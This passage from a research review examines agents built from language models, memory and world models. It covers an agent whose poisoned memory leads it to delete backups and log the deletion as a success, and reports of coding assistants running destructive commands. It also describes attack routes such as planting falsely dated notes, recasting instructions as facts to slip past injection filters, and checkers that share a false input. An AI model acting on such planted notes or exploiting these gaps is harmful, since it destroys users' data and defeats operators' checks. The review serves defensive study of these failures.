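where J is the expected total reward. The paper proves that if an agent can vary its policy continuously, every world model that is not a perfect guide to the order of policies has such a pair, apart from trivial cases. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions.

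The two policies might differ by a negligible amount, so the proof doesn't predict disaster. A further result gives a limit within which large reversals can't occur. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds ε in both the model and reality as long as

planning horizon < √(ε/δ)

where δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state. With an error of 1 per cent and a tolerance of one unit of reward, the guarantee covers fewer than ten steps.

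### Beliefs that outlive the facts

A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who mentions cycling to work and, months later, a broken leg. An assistant should then stop suggesting bicycle routes, even though the second remark doesn't contradict the first. The researchers built 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best answered 55.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption if the user's question contained it.

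The maintenance agent could make the same mistake if it reads that a team has moved its backups but doesn't connect this to its note about old build files. Wang and colleagues found few tests that directly trace such a memory error to harm in operation.

A model may rely on an old note even when it also has current information. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models a stale note alongside an authoritative current value. When the note was plainly older, the smallest model followed it 19 per cent of the time and the others almost never did. Giving the note a later date than the current value raised reliance on it by an average of 26 percentage points in the smallest model and 56 in the largest. A date one day later was enough to cause the effect. Memory software could do this by accident if it puts today's date on an old fact when it merges or rewrites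 a note. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the models behind commercial agents.

### Outcomes credited to the wrong action

Safety filters can create false lessons of their own. Suppose a robot proposes to drive quickly towards a glass door, and a filter substitutes a stop. The robot doesn't crash. There are two ways to record what happened:

(proposed action, outcome) = (drive quickly, no crash)

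(executed action, outcome) = (stop, no crash)

A world model that learns physical cause and effect from the first record will learn that driving quickly towards glass is safe. If 80 per cent of these approaches would end in a crash and the filter stops 95 per cent of those crashes, the record will show crashes in only 4 per cent of approaches. A developer who sees that figure might relax the filter, or use the new model as a runtime checker, which would then issue false permits.

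Wang and colleagues point out that the first record suits a model of the whole system, including the filter, but such a model becomes unreliable as soon as someone changes the filter. They cite Recovery RL, a 2021 study that tested in simulation how the choice of recorded action affects what a policy learns. The study did not retrain a world model on mislabelled records, so the argument that they endanger world models rests mainly on reasoning from the example.

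### One weakness, two causes

Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the room task to an error in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. After they corrected the positions and retrained the model, the planner's success rate rose from 39 to 82 per cent. A poisoning attack that altered the positions in the same way would have caused the same failures.

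An attacker can look for any of these weaknesses instead of creating a new one. Someone who can query a world model could search for situations where its predictions are too optimistic, then create one. Someone who can write to an agent's memory could put a later date on an outdated fact. An attacker might also make a reasonable request during a minor task and wait for the agent to apply it more widely. A filter for malicious content would find nothing in such a request, as Liang and colleagues note. Repeatedly triggering a robot's safety filter could fill its records with misleading successes, though this seems to be untested.

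The risks differ in size even when the cause is the same. Let p(x) be how often situation x arises by chance, and h(x) the expected harm when it does:

risk from accidents = sum of p(x) × h(x) over all situations

harm an attacker can cause = the largest h(x) among the situations the attacker can bring about

A rare error adds little to the average harm that occurs without an attacker, but it may determine how much harm an attacker can cause. Correcting the error reduces both. Tests under ordinary or randomly disturbed conditions measure only the harm without an attacker, which is why Wang and colleagues do not accept them as evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts.

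## Failures that pass from one component to another

A false note in memory does limited damage if it misleads only the language model, because a runtime checker may still block the resulting command. The danger is greater if the world model also receives the note and predicts that acting on it is safe. If the agent then records the result as a success, memory will contain the false note and a new record that appears to support it.

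### From a false note to a new record

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, write such a route as a chain:

r → Δz → Δp → ΔJ → Δrank → Δa → H → ΔD

The source r can be an attack or an accident, and Δ marks a change from what the system would otherwise have held or done. The source changes the internal state z, which changes the predicted futures p. The changed predictions alter J, the estimated safety cost of each plan, and so the planner's ranking of the plans. The system then takes a different action a, which causes the harm H. The outcome changes D, the observations, memories or training data available next time.

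A failure may skip some components. If someone tampers with the safety costs, for example, the ranking changes even if every prediction is accurate. A failure can also stop at any component.

Suppose one directory on the maintenance agent's server holds the only backups of a customer database. A stranger's ticket has caused the memory software to store a note that the directory contains only old build files. Weeks later, the disk fills up again.

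| Link | What happens |
|---|---|
| Source | The memory software retrieves the false note for the new ticket |
| State | The language model and the world model both receive a description of the server in which the directory holds build files |
| Prediction | The world model predicts no errors and disk usage of 60 per cent, and nothing about lost backups |
| Cost | The runtime checker finds no broken safety rule |
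| Ranking | Deleting the files ranks above moving them to a spare disk, which takes longer |
| Action | The command runs |
| Harm | The company loses its backups |
| New data | The agent records that this command, in this directory, cleared the alarm |

The note influences the command that the language model proposes and also supplies part of the simulated server on which the world model tests that command. The deletion is harmless on the simulated server, so the world model may be working exactly as its developer intended.

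This failure depends on how the developer connected the components. In this case, the software gives the world model a description of the server that comes partly from the agent's notes. If the software listed the directory's actual contents just before each prediction, the description would include the names of the backup files, and the world model might predict that they would be lost.

The step in the last row turns the chain into a loop. The agent records a success because the real screen matches the predicted one, and the loss stays hidden until somebody needs a backup. Liu and colleagues describe a similar final phase of a backdoor, which they call reinforcement, in which the system stores the outcome of the attack as legitimate experience.

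The new record is also more persuasive than the old false note, because it rests on a command that the agent ran itself rather than on a stranger's ticket. Rewriting a claim can also make it sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent answered questions in another. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had.

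Lin and colleagues also point out that the poisoning ends before the later action begins, so a detector that examines one exchange at a time can't observe both. In this example, a filter that checks the ticket and the deletion separately finds no deletion in the first and no sign of the stranger in the second.

In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues describe an agent's abilities as nested layers, with perception innermost and memory and tools outermost. They warn that compromises of inner layers spread outward. In the maintenance agent, the error also spreads inward, because a stored note determines what the system takes to be in the directory.

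### Why a shared input weakens a second check

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables several safeguards at once. For example, two cooling pumps offer little protection against a power cut if both run on the same supply. The maintenance agent has the same weakness because its safeguards rely on the same false note.

Suppose that the memory software retrieves the note in 40 per cent of tasks and that the language model follows it in half of those. The agent then proposes a harmful deletion in 20 per cent of tasks. The share that actually runs depends on the checker:

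independent checker: 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.01

checker that reads the same note: 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.12

The independent checker approves 5 per cent of the harmful deletions, for reasons unrelated to the note, so 1 per cent of tasks end in harm. The other checker also reads the note and approves 60 per cent of the harmful deletions, so 12 per cent of tasks end in harm.

An ordinary test could miss most of this difference. Suppose a test contains 1,000 unsafe commands, only 50 of which involve a false note that the checker also reads. If the second checker errs on 60 per cent of those 50 and 5 per cent of the rest, its overall error rate will be 7.75 per cent. A developer who multiplied this rate by the 20 per cent of tasks with a harmful proposal would expect harm in about 1.6 per cent of tasks, but the true figure is 12 per cent.

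Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less than it seems to. If two checkers read the note and each errs 60 per cent of the time, with their errors otherwise independent, harm still occurs in 7.2 per cent of tasks. Using one note-reading checker followed by one independent checker reduces this to 0.6 per cent. The loop can also increase the harm rate over time. If the agent's record of its success raised the retrieval rate from 40 to 60 per cent, the harm rate with a single note-reading checker would rise from 12 to 18 per cent.

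The first two numbers in the example are realistic. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues found that the software retrieved planted text in 31 to 93 per cent of later tasks, and agents acted on it in 14 to 64 per cent of those. Both rates varied with the memory system and the attack text. The 60 per cent error rate is an assumption, because no published experiment seems to have given an agent and its predictive checker the same false note.

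There is evidence that checkers fail together even without one. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested language models that judge an agent's proposed actions, and a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The test set contained 560 actions that a checker should block. For each pair of checkers, the table compares the share of these actions that both missed with the share expected if their errors were independent.

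| Pair | Separate miss rates | Expected joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed an unsafe action, the other missed it about half the time. Yang also expresses the result as an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

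P_joint is the rate at which all layers miss together, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two independent judges would have a combined score of 2, but this pair has a score of about 1.3.

Some actions are hard for any judge to assess, which explains between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on the measure of difficulty. The rules avoid much of the overlap because they don't use a language model's output, but they missed 53 per cent of the unsafe actions in a set from cloud computing and other fields that they were not written for. Rules that took their list of protected directories from the agent's notes would presumably lose their independence as well.

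These figures describe a fixed set of actions, with no attacker trying to defeat both layers. Each checker saw only the action, not the agent's memory, so the figures don't measure how much a shared false note would add. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by agents, explains why it would probably add something. A second agent that writes tests for a program gives a more independent check only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's misunderstanding, for example from its code or explanation. Using the same underlying model for both agents may preserve some of the shared error even when they read different material.

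Common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail, is an old problem, and its probability is calculated the same way for pumps as for components that check an AI system's work. It is less familiar for the cause to be an ordinary sentence, and for the system to be able to write the next such sentence itself. Conventional systems that learn from their own logs have a related weakness, but they usually don't treat those logs as instructions.

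### How far experiments have followed the chain

Wang and colleagues, who covered research available up to September 2026, give two examples of attacks that passed from a world model to another component. In BadDreamer, poisoned video clips corrupted a driving model's forecasts, and the error passed to a planner whose own training data was sound. In the experiment by Rathbun and colleagues, altered images corrupted the imagined experience, which then corrupted the policy trained on it.

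Both attacks cross a boundary between components, but neither completes the loop. Wang and colleagues write that to demonstrate a complete loop, researchers would have to trace an attacked action into newly stored experience, through a further update and on to later behaviour, all in the same system. The survey found no such demonstration. It concentrates on memory as observation histories and latent states, and treats attacks on stored notes only as background.

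*MemoryDojo*, from November 2026, shows that false content can pass from memory to a language model and back into memory. Yang and colleagues left the retrieved notes out of the record that the memory software received after each session, so the software could not copy old notes into new ones. False content could return to memory only through the events of the session or through the software's reworking of its own entries. It returned in all five memory systems, even when the attack text had not been improved for each one.

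In runs that mixed email, travel, banking and workplace chat, false content aimed at one area also affected tasks in the others with four of the five memory systems, though less often than in its own area. None of these tests included a world model.

*AdvSim2Real* (2026) tests a language model combined with a world model, but without persistent memory. It trains web agents in a learned simulation of the web to resist prompt injection. After one of the agent's actions, an attacker supplies text, the world model predicts a next page that contains it, and the agent continues from that page. This shows how hostile text can reach an agent through a world model's prediction. But the world model sometimes leaves out the attacker's text or removes a button that the task requires, so the agent may fail because of a poor simulation rather than the attack.

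*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) traces an attack on a robot from its language-model planner to physical action. The attacker alters the text description of the robot's surroundings that the planner reads. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the false description still leads to the attacker's intended result under the constraints of execution. This is stronger evidence than a bad plan alone, but the attack does not involve a world model's predictions or stored memory.

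| Study | Where the error enters | Furthest effect tested | Missing from the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Tool result | Later behaviour and new memories | World model |
| *AdvSim2Real* | Web page | Behaviour on predicted pages | Persistent memory |
| *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* | Description of the surroundings | Executed plan | World model and persistent memory |
| Imgrund and colleagues | Script or command | Predicted screen text | Executed action and persistent memory |
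| Rathbun and colleagues | Recordings used in training | Trained policy's behaviour in simulation | Language-model agent and persistent memory |

These results can't be assumed to form a single chain, even where the last effect in one row resembles the first in another. Each study used a different system, and an error that passes to one component may weaken before it reaches the next. LingBot-VA, for example, kept doing its tasks almost perfectly when its forecasts were badly corrupted. As of late 2026, no public experiment seems to have shown a false memory misleading both a language model and a world model and then returning to memory through the resulting action. The loss of the backups is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

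*When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots, suggests a way to test whether failures pass from one component to another. It examines two ways a wrong answer can affect a later conversation. The memory software may store the answer, or the user may believe it and ask a question that assumes it. The researchers built 144 conversations and ran each in four versions, with the error entering through the memory, the next question, both or neither.

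The same design would work for the maintenance agent, with the language model and the world model as the two routes. Suppose that the language model proposes the harmful deletion in 20 per cent of tasks when it may receive the false note, as before, and in 1 per cent when it never does. With the error rates used above for the checker, these would be the shares of tasks that end in harm:

| | World model never gets the note | World model gets the same note |
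|---|---|---|
| Language model never gets the note | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Language model may get the note | 1% | 12% |

Xiao and colleagues define the interaction between two routes as the effect of using both, minus the separate effects of each. Here it is

12 − 1 − 0.6 + 0.05 = 10.45 percentage points

Most of the harm would therefore occur only when the note reaches both components. A real experiment might find a much smaller interaction, in which case combining the components would add little risk beyond what each poses alone. The experiment would need no unusual resources, since open-source agents, memory systems and at least one world model for terminals are already available.

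### Finding the first corrupted component

A bad action often results from an earlier mistake, although an investigator will naturally look first at the action itself, such as the command that deleted the backups. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified mistakes from 1,122 agent runs. Faulty actions made up 45 per cent of all mistakes but only 24 per cent of first mistakes, while faulty reasoning and planning made up 35 per cent of all mistakes and 46 per cent of first mistakes.

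*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of the error and its first symptom. In 85 of the runs, the error passed through at least two parts of the system. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. The runs did not come from combined systems, but the median gives an idea of how far back an investigator may have to look.

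Wang and colleagues propose assigning a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety became wrong, and treating everything later as propagation. For the lost backups, the stage where the failure began depends on what the logs contain.

| What the logs show | Where the failure began |
|---|---|
| The ticket made a false claim about the directory | Incoming data |
| The ticket was accurate but the note was not | Memory |
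| The note was accurate until someone moved the backups there | Memory, which had gone out of date |
| The world model's input listed the backups, but its prediction left out their loss | World model |
| The prediction included the loss, but the checker ignored it | Evaluation of the plan |
| The checker approved one command and the server ran another | Execution |

An investigator who knows only that the checker approved the command and that the backups are gone can't tell most of these cases apart. The investigator also needs the original ticket, every version of the note with dates, and logs that show which notes reached which component. The logs must also include the world model's full input, output and version. A record of the rejected plans and their scores would show whether the prediction changed the decision. The investigator also needs the approved command, the executed command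 and a check of the server's contents that doesn't rely on the terminal output.

Comparing predictions with results is not enough to detect a failure or identify its cause. In this example, the two match although the backups are gone. When they differ, Wang and colleagues note, the cause may be a faulty world model, but it may also be an outdated observation, an outside disturbance or an action that the system did not carry out as proposed.

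A failure may also have more than one origin. In 26 of the 95 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. If a false note and a badly written safety rule were both necessary for the deletion, naming only the earlier fault, the note, would leave the rule in place. When the evidence doesn't identify a single origin, Wang and colleagues list several or leave the origin unresolved.

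Public reports of real failures seldom contain enough detail to trace how a failure passed from one component to another. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents with coding assistants, found that the assistants confidently ran destructive operations based on stale memory. But the reports rarely included internal records of what the assistant did, so the researchers often could not separate faults in the language model from faults in the software around it.

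An investigator also has to consider whether an attacker changed the logs. *MemMark* (2026) points out that when provenance is kept in the memory store, someone who can edit a note can usually also edit the field that records its source, or invent a history for it. Keeping logs where neither the agent nor anyone who controls its memory can reach them avoids this problem.

*MemLineage* (2026) keeps an append-only log, protected by cryptographic fingerprints that reveal later changes. It also builds a graph that links memory p to memory c if p was in the language model's input when the agent wrote c. This tends to include too much, because a note written with 20 others in the input has 20 possible parents. MemLineage therefore estimates how strongly each parent influenced the new note and can ignore those below a threshold, which gives an attacker a reason to keep the apparent influence low.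 The graph links only memories, so someone investigating the maintenance agent would also have to include the server description, the prediction and the checker's verdict.

A link in such a graph shows that one record could have influenced another. To find out whether it did, an investigator can replay the task with one item removed or corrected and everything else unchanged. *MemAudit* (2026) uses this kind of test to rank suspicious memories after an agent has done something harmful. For the maintenance agent, the investigator could correct the note in the world model's input but not in the language model's, and then do the reverse. The replay would need the original model versions and a safe copy of the server as it was before the deletion. It would also need several runs, because language models can respond differently to the same input.

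Replay can mislead an investigator once the agent has saved the result of acting on a false note. Suppose the memory holds both the false note and a record of the successful deletion, and either is enough to make the agent repeat the command. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so testing the records one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither causes the behavior. The investigator has to remove the note together with everything derived from it. Lin and colleagues report a similar result for learned skills. Deleting the harmful original skills restored little of an agent's lost performance, while also deleting the skills derived from them restored more, though not all of it.

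The false belief may also survive outside the memory. In the conversations Xiao and colleagues studied, correcting the memory removed 70.2 per cent of the remaining error, correcting the user's later questions removed 27.5 per cent, and correcting both removed 98.3 per cent. An administrator who has read the maintenance agent's reports might likewise write a new ticket describing the directory as a store of build files. An investigator who examined only the agent's memory would miss that route, and the new ticket would look like independent confirmation of the note.

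## Defences and recovery

The false note about the build files would have done no harm if the memory software had rejected it, if the world model had received a real listing of the directory, or if the maintenance agent had lacked permission to delete anything there. These defences counter three weaknesses of the combined system, which could treat data as instructions, treat a prediction as permission to act, and carry out a decision without a separate check. If the system had also kept the apparent success out of memory until someone had checked the backups, it would not have learned from an unverified result.

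### Between data and instructions

Developers already have filters for prompt injection, so the easiest defence is to run them on whatever an agent might store. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on MPBench, their benchmark of memory attacks. The researchers distinguished attacks with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something or a claim repeated many times, from attacks without them, such as a false fact or an invented account of a past success.

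| Filter | All attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Detected, explicit signs | Detected, no explicit signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

The filters missed some attacks because they look for commands to the model, and a plausible false fact isn't a command. PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as the filter, did best, but even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would flag far more harmless inputs than attacks if attacks were rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then among 100,000 inputs it would catch about 68 of the 100 attacks and flag about 1,000 harmless inputs.

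Retraining on memory attacks had mixed results. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.7 per cent, but its false alarm rate also rose, to 5.3 per cent. PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 61.6 per cent. CommandSans improved on both measures, with its detection rate rising to 61 per cent and its false alarm rate falling from 45 to 8.7 per cent. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. That seems right for false facts, but they understate the improvement in CommandSans.

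Phrasing matters too. When Torres and colleagues tried PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini on their own malicious emails and invitations, it detected 85 per cent of those written as firm instructions and 6 per cent of those written as polite statements. They therefore built AM-Sentry, which asks whether a memory is safe to keep instead of whether it looks like an attack. In its middle setting, a language model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on four qualities, and fixed formulas combine the scores:

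usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The software stores a memory only if its usefulness score is above 0.4 and its vulnerability score is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, and a plain fact has a type score of 0. A statement by the user has an origin score of 1, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a vulnerability score of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the software rejects it.

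The formula leaves two gaps. A fact scores 0 for vulnerability whatever its source, so the false claim about the build files would enter memory if the model rated it essential for future tasks. A user's request to stop asking for confirmation also scores 0, because the user is a fully trusted source. Liang and colleagues found that memories of this kind can cause failures without any attacker, and they regard preventing such failures as an open problem, both when agents write memories and when they act on them.

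In AM-Sentry's strictest setting, a model checks each memory against a seven-point list, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, contradicts other memories or is impossible to verify. A second model then checks for signs that malicious text has manipulated the first. A separate filter can check memories again when they are retrieved and drop any that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

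The strictest setting reduced the share of attacks stored from about 98 per cent to an average of 15 per cent with three of the four language models, but with the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, 77 per cent were still stored. With the retrieval screen added, the share that changed the agent's behaviour fell from about 60 per cent to less than 12 per cent on average, or to 20 per cent with Llama.

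The defence made the agents only slightly less useful in tests by Torres and colleagues, who had them answer questions and carry out tasks about a simulated working week. With a memory system called A-Mem, the agents chose the right tool about as often as before, and their answers' similarity to the reference, scored from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 in the affected settings. Llama lost more usefulness because it also blocked legitimate memories. The researchers chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could rewrite an instruction as a fact.

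### Labels, expiry dates and placement

A provenance label helps only if it stays with a record when the record is rewritten. Lin and colleagues describe how a claim can look more authoritative than it is after it has been summarised, when a trusted tool repeats it from a stranger's text, or when several planted sources agree on it. One design in their survey, TMA-NM, ties a record's authority to its authenticated origin, so summarising the record can't raise its authority. The designer checked this rule in a formal model, but the guarantee depends on the software labelling every origin correctly.

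Even with correct labels, the agent must still decide how much to distrust people it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues report a study in which heavier penalties for untrusted sources restored accuracy under attack but could also exclude true evidence. The maintenance agent could face this problem because most of its tickets may come from people it can't authenticate, and most of those tickets are presumably accurate.

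An expiry date limits how long a false note can do harm. Liu and colleagues recommend one for every long-term memory, along with access controls and consistency checks. The protection depends on what renews the date. Lin and colleagues warn that software which keeps recently or frequently used records may preserve poisoned ones and discard legitimate ones. If every disk alarm renewed the note about build files, the note would never expire. Setting the expiry date from the last actual inspection of the directory would avoid this, but it would require repeated inspections.

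Another idea is to take memories out of the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, and present them as data. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested this on 231 long web-browsing tasks by placing the same misleading memory text below each page that the agent read. The text did as much damage there as it had in the system prompt. Presenting memories as data therefore doesn't stop an agent from relying on them, at least in web browsing.

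Keeping one user's records separate from another's is easier than checking whether records are true, because software can check who owns a record without understanding its text. Lin and colleagues describe tests with synthetic users in which dividing the memory by user, or checking who owned each retrieved record, could block leaks between users.

### Between prediction and permission

For agents that rely on a world model, Imgrund and colleagues recommend treating both the agent and the model as untrusted components. They based their specific proposals on the causes of misprediction they identified, but did not measure how well any of the proposals works.

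The first measure is to give the world model facts about the real machine, such as the time, processor type, current load and operating system, and tools for looking up more. The training data must contain such facts from many different machines, or the model may not learn to use them. Adding these facts makes the input longer and may expose more of the machine's settings.

The facts a simulation relies on can change before the real command runs. Operating systems have a similar, long-known problem when a program checks a file and someone replaces it before the program uses it. Suppose a script deletes a random sample of old logs. If the real script draws new random numbers after the simulation, it can delete different logs from the ones the checker approved. The software can prevent this by generating the numbers once and using them in both runs. The same method works for dates, but it can't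 stop another company's website from changing.

It also can't determine the outcome of a race between processes in advance. In the earlier script, three processes each wrote a letter, and the letters could arrive in any of six orders. An attacker could make one of those orders harmful. The software can request several rollouts and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but no number of rollouts can establish which order will occur. The operating system determines the order during the real run, partly based on what else the machine is doing, so the information needed to predict it doesn't exist when the world model makes its prediction.

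Agreement between rollouts is weak reassurance. Qwen-AgentWorld tended to predict the order in which processes appear in the script, so 100 rollouts might all show the same harmless result. Even a model that sampled the orders with their true probabilities could easily miss a rare one. If the harmful order has a 1 per cent chance, 20 rollouts will miss it with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A checker could reject any script with a race condition unless every possible execution order is safe. It could also make the processes run one at a time, which removes the race but is slower than running them together.

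A real sandbox would expose most misreadings of code, but it can also miss race conditions, because operations may happen in a different order on the next run. If the sandbox doesn't include a system's backups, it can't show that an action would destroy them. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, trial runs did not reliably make agents safer.

Limits on running time and memory are more dependable, because they stop an endless job even if the world model predicted that it would finish in a second. Imgrund and colleagues also want limits on the tokens the world model uses to reason, the tokens it produces and the tokens the agent reads back. Stopping a job can also do damage. For example, a database upgrade interrupted halfway through may leave data that neither the old program nor the new one can read.

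To reduce prompt injection, the software can remove comments and unused functions from a script before simulating it. Developers could also train world models on deliberately misleading code, or leave out the training that teaches them to follow instructions. A model that operators can configure through its prompt would still need some of that training, because it has to follow some instructions.

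### Between decision and action

A permission that the language model can't change still applies when every note and prediction is wrong. If the maintenance agent's account can delete files only in two scratch directories, a false note about a third directory can't cause the agent to delete files there. Lin and colleagues describe several systems that go further and prevent untrusted content from determining which tools an agent uses. None of these controls can prevent mistakes in actions the agent is permitted to take.

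Two designs in the same survey narrow that remaining area. PerMIT has the user confirm an exact value for a particular tool, so approving one email address doesn't approve another. Proof-of-Execution Memory applies when an agent would skip a safety check because its notes list the check as complete. The agent must first consult a receipt from the trusted software that carries out actions, and a false note can't replace that receipt.

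*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* describes PHILIA, a household robot system with persistent memory and a gateway between the language model and the motors. The language model can request only functions that the robot lists as available, such as moving to a named room. Before passing on a request, the software checks that the user is authorised and has given any required confirmation, and that the robot is ready. Only one function at a time can move a given robot. Retrieved memories help the language model interpret a request, but stored text can't directly control a motor.

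The strongest language models chose the right function for 89 to 94 per cent of robot requests in the test set. Two Claude models rejected all 115 utterances unrelated to the robot, while a small local model accepted about 22 of them. In the version Astribot deployed, full routing took a median of 3.6 seconds. The tests included no attacks. A false note about a guest's allergy could pass every check, because serving food is an authorised request and the robot may be ready to do it.

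A runtime shield adds explicit limits on movement. For a robot approaching a glass door, a simple rule would allow forward motion only while

d > vτ + v²/(2b)

where d is the distance to the door, v the robot's speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and b the rate at which they slow the robot. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.45 metres to stop. If it can always brake this well and the measurements are right, the shield guarantees that it won't hit the door.

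The shield lets the robot continue when it is half a metre from the glass door. If a slippery floor halves its braking, the robot needs 0.70 metres to stop and hits the glass at about 0.6 metres per second. A sticker that hides the door would make the measured distance d wrong, and an overloaded computer would make the reaction time τ longer than the rule assumes. In all three cases the proof is still correct, but its assumptions no longer describe the robot.

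Research shields use more elaborate versions of the same idea. Wang and colleagues describe designs that allow a command only if it would leave a safe backup movement available. Some change the proposed command as little as possible, and others hand control to a simpler, trusted controller. Their guarantees may require an accurate state estimate, a limit on outside disturbances and a calculation that finishes in time. Some guarantee safety only with a stated probability.

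Liu and colleagues add that a shield should check the whole planned path, since a series of individually safe steps can end somewhere unsafe. They also say the shield should be independent of the world model. A shield that stops a robot too often makes the robot less useful, so they recommend measuring false blocks, extra computation and lost task performance alongside prevented harm.

### Between experience and learning

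If an agent learns from every result immediately, one false success can have a lasting effect on its behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping new experience in an isolated store before using it to update a model or policy. The developer can then authenticate its source, check its timestamps, look for duplicates and hidden triggers, and compare it with other records from the same situation. For the maintenance agent, the record of a cleared alarm would stay in the store until a separate check confirmed that the backups still existed.

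The checks shouldn't discard records just because they are unusual. Emergency stops and hidden pedestrians are rare, but a world model that never learns from them will be more dangerous. Filtering out the worst-fitting records also backfired against the SWAAP poisoning attack. Wang and colleagues instead recommend keeping records of rare events that are physically plausible and isolating records whose source or timing nobody can verify.

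Before an updated model takes control, it should pass the same fixed safety tests as its predecessor. It can then run alongside the old model, or with limited authority, while engineers compare its predictions with what happens. If the results get worse, the engineers can stop the model from learning, restore the earlier version or restrict where the system operates. Fixed tests will still miss any backdoor whose trigger isn't in them.

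Wang and colleagues describe their memory safeguards as engineering requirements that nobody has directly evaluated in world-model systems. They also found little direct evidence on how to renew a safety case automatically for a world model that keeps changing. Quarantine is sensible, but its success rate against these attacks is unknown.

### Recovering from a compromise

If the maintenance agent has already deleted the backups, the first step is to suspend its permission to act, write memories and learn, while preserving the logs. The second is to repair the damage outside the agent. Restoring an old version of the agent's memory won't bring back the customer's files, which have to come from another copy.

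Cleaning the agent itself makes sense only after that. A false belief can survive in several places, and each recovery action removes it from only some of them.

| Action | What it removes | What may remain | How to test the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the session | Current conversation and latent state | Stored memories and trained weights | Repeat the request in a new session with memory switched off |
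| Delete a memory | The record and any copies the software finds | Summaries, caches and old snapshots | Ask related questions and compare with an agent that never had the record |
| Replace the world model | False lessons in its weights | Policies trained on its predictions | Compare its predictions with real results, including near suspected triggers |
| Retrain the policy | Harmful habits in its weights | A faulty world model that could teach them again | Run the policy in the real or original environment, with suspected triggers present |

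Earlier attacks show why one test can't replace another. Clearing a TrojanWorld agent's latent state would end the lingering effect of the coloured ball, but the next ball would start it again because the backdoor is in the weights. In the experiment by Rathbun and colleagues, the world model's weights never changed, so installing a fresh copy wouldn't fix a policy that had already trained on the model's corrupted predictions. Conversely, replacing the planner wouldn't stop the BadDreamer attack, because the new planner would still receive false forecasts from the poisoned video model. The order of repair also matters, because a policy retrained before the developer replaces a faulty world model may learn the same mistake again.

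Deleting a memory thoroughly can be expensive. LinEra, a system that Lin and colleagues describe, records every source that was visible when the agent wrote a memory. Deleting a source makes all the memories derived from it unreadable. In tests on ten long conversations, researchers deleted 1 per cent of the conversational turns:

| How the agent wrote its memories | Derived memories erased | Answer score before | Answer score after |
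|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Summaries of four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

Most of the erased memories probably contained nothing that needed deleting. Smaller summaries made deletion far less destructive and led to better answers even before anything was deleted. However, the scores come from a single small language model and were measured before any attempt to rebuild the lost memories.

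*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more selective method, which follows a graph from a faulty memory to the claims, plans and actions that relied on it, keeps whatever has independent support and replays the affected steps. In scenarios about shopping, travel and customer support, it achieved the best immediate recovery of the methods compared, but the faults later returned more often than after broader recalculation, especially when the problem was an outdated fact. The method assumes that someone has already identified the faulty memory, that the logs are complete and that the agent can reset or compensate for its actions. The paper reports only one run for each configuration.

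An older snapshot can restore useful memories quickly, but it may also restore a password that the user has since asked the agent to forget. Lin and colleagues therefore require the software to apply later deletions and changes in access rights to the snapshot before anyone uses it.

They define successful forgetting as a limit, ε, on the probability that a test question exposes the deleted content. If the questions are independent and representative, and none of n exposes it, the true rate is below about

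3/n

with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty clean answers still allow a rate of 10 per cent, and a limit of 1 per cent requires about 300. An attacker won't choose representative questions, so some tests should deliberately search for the weakest point.

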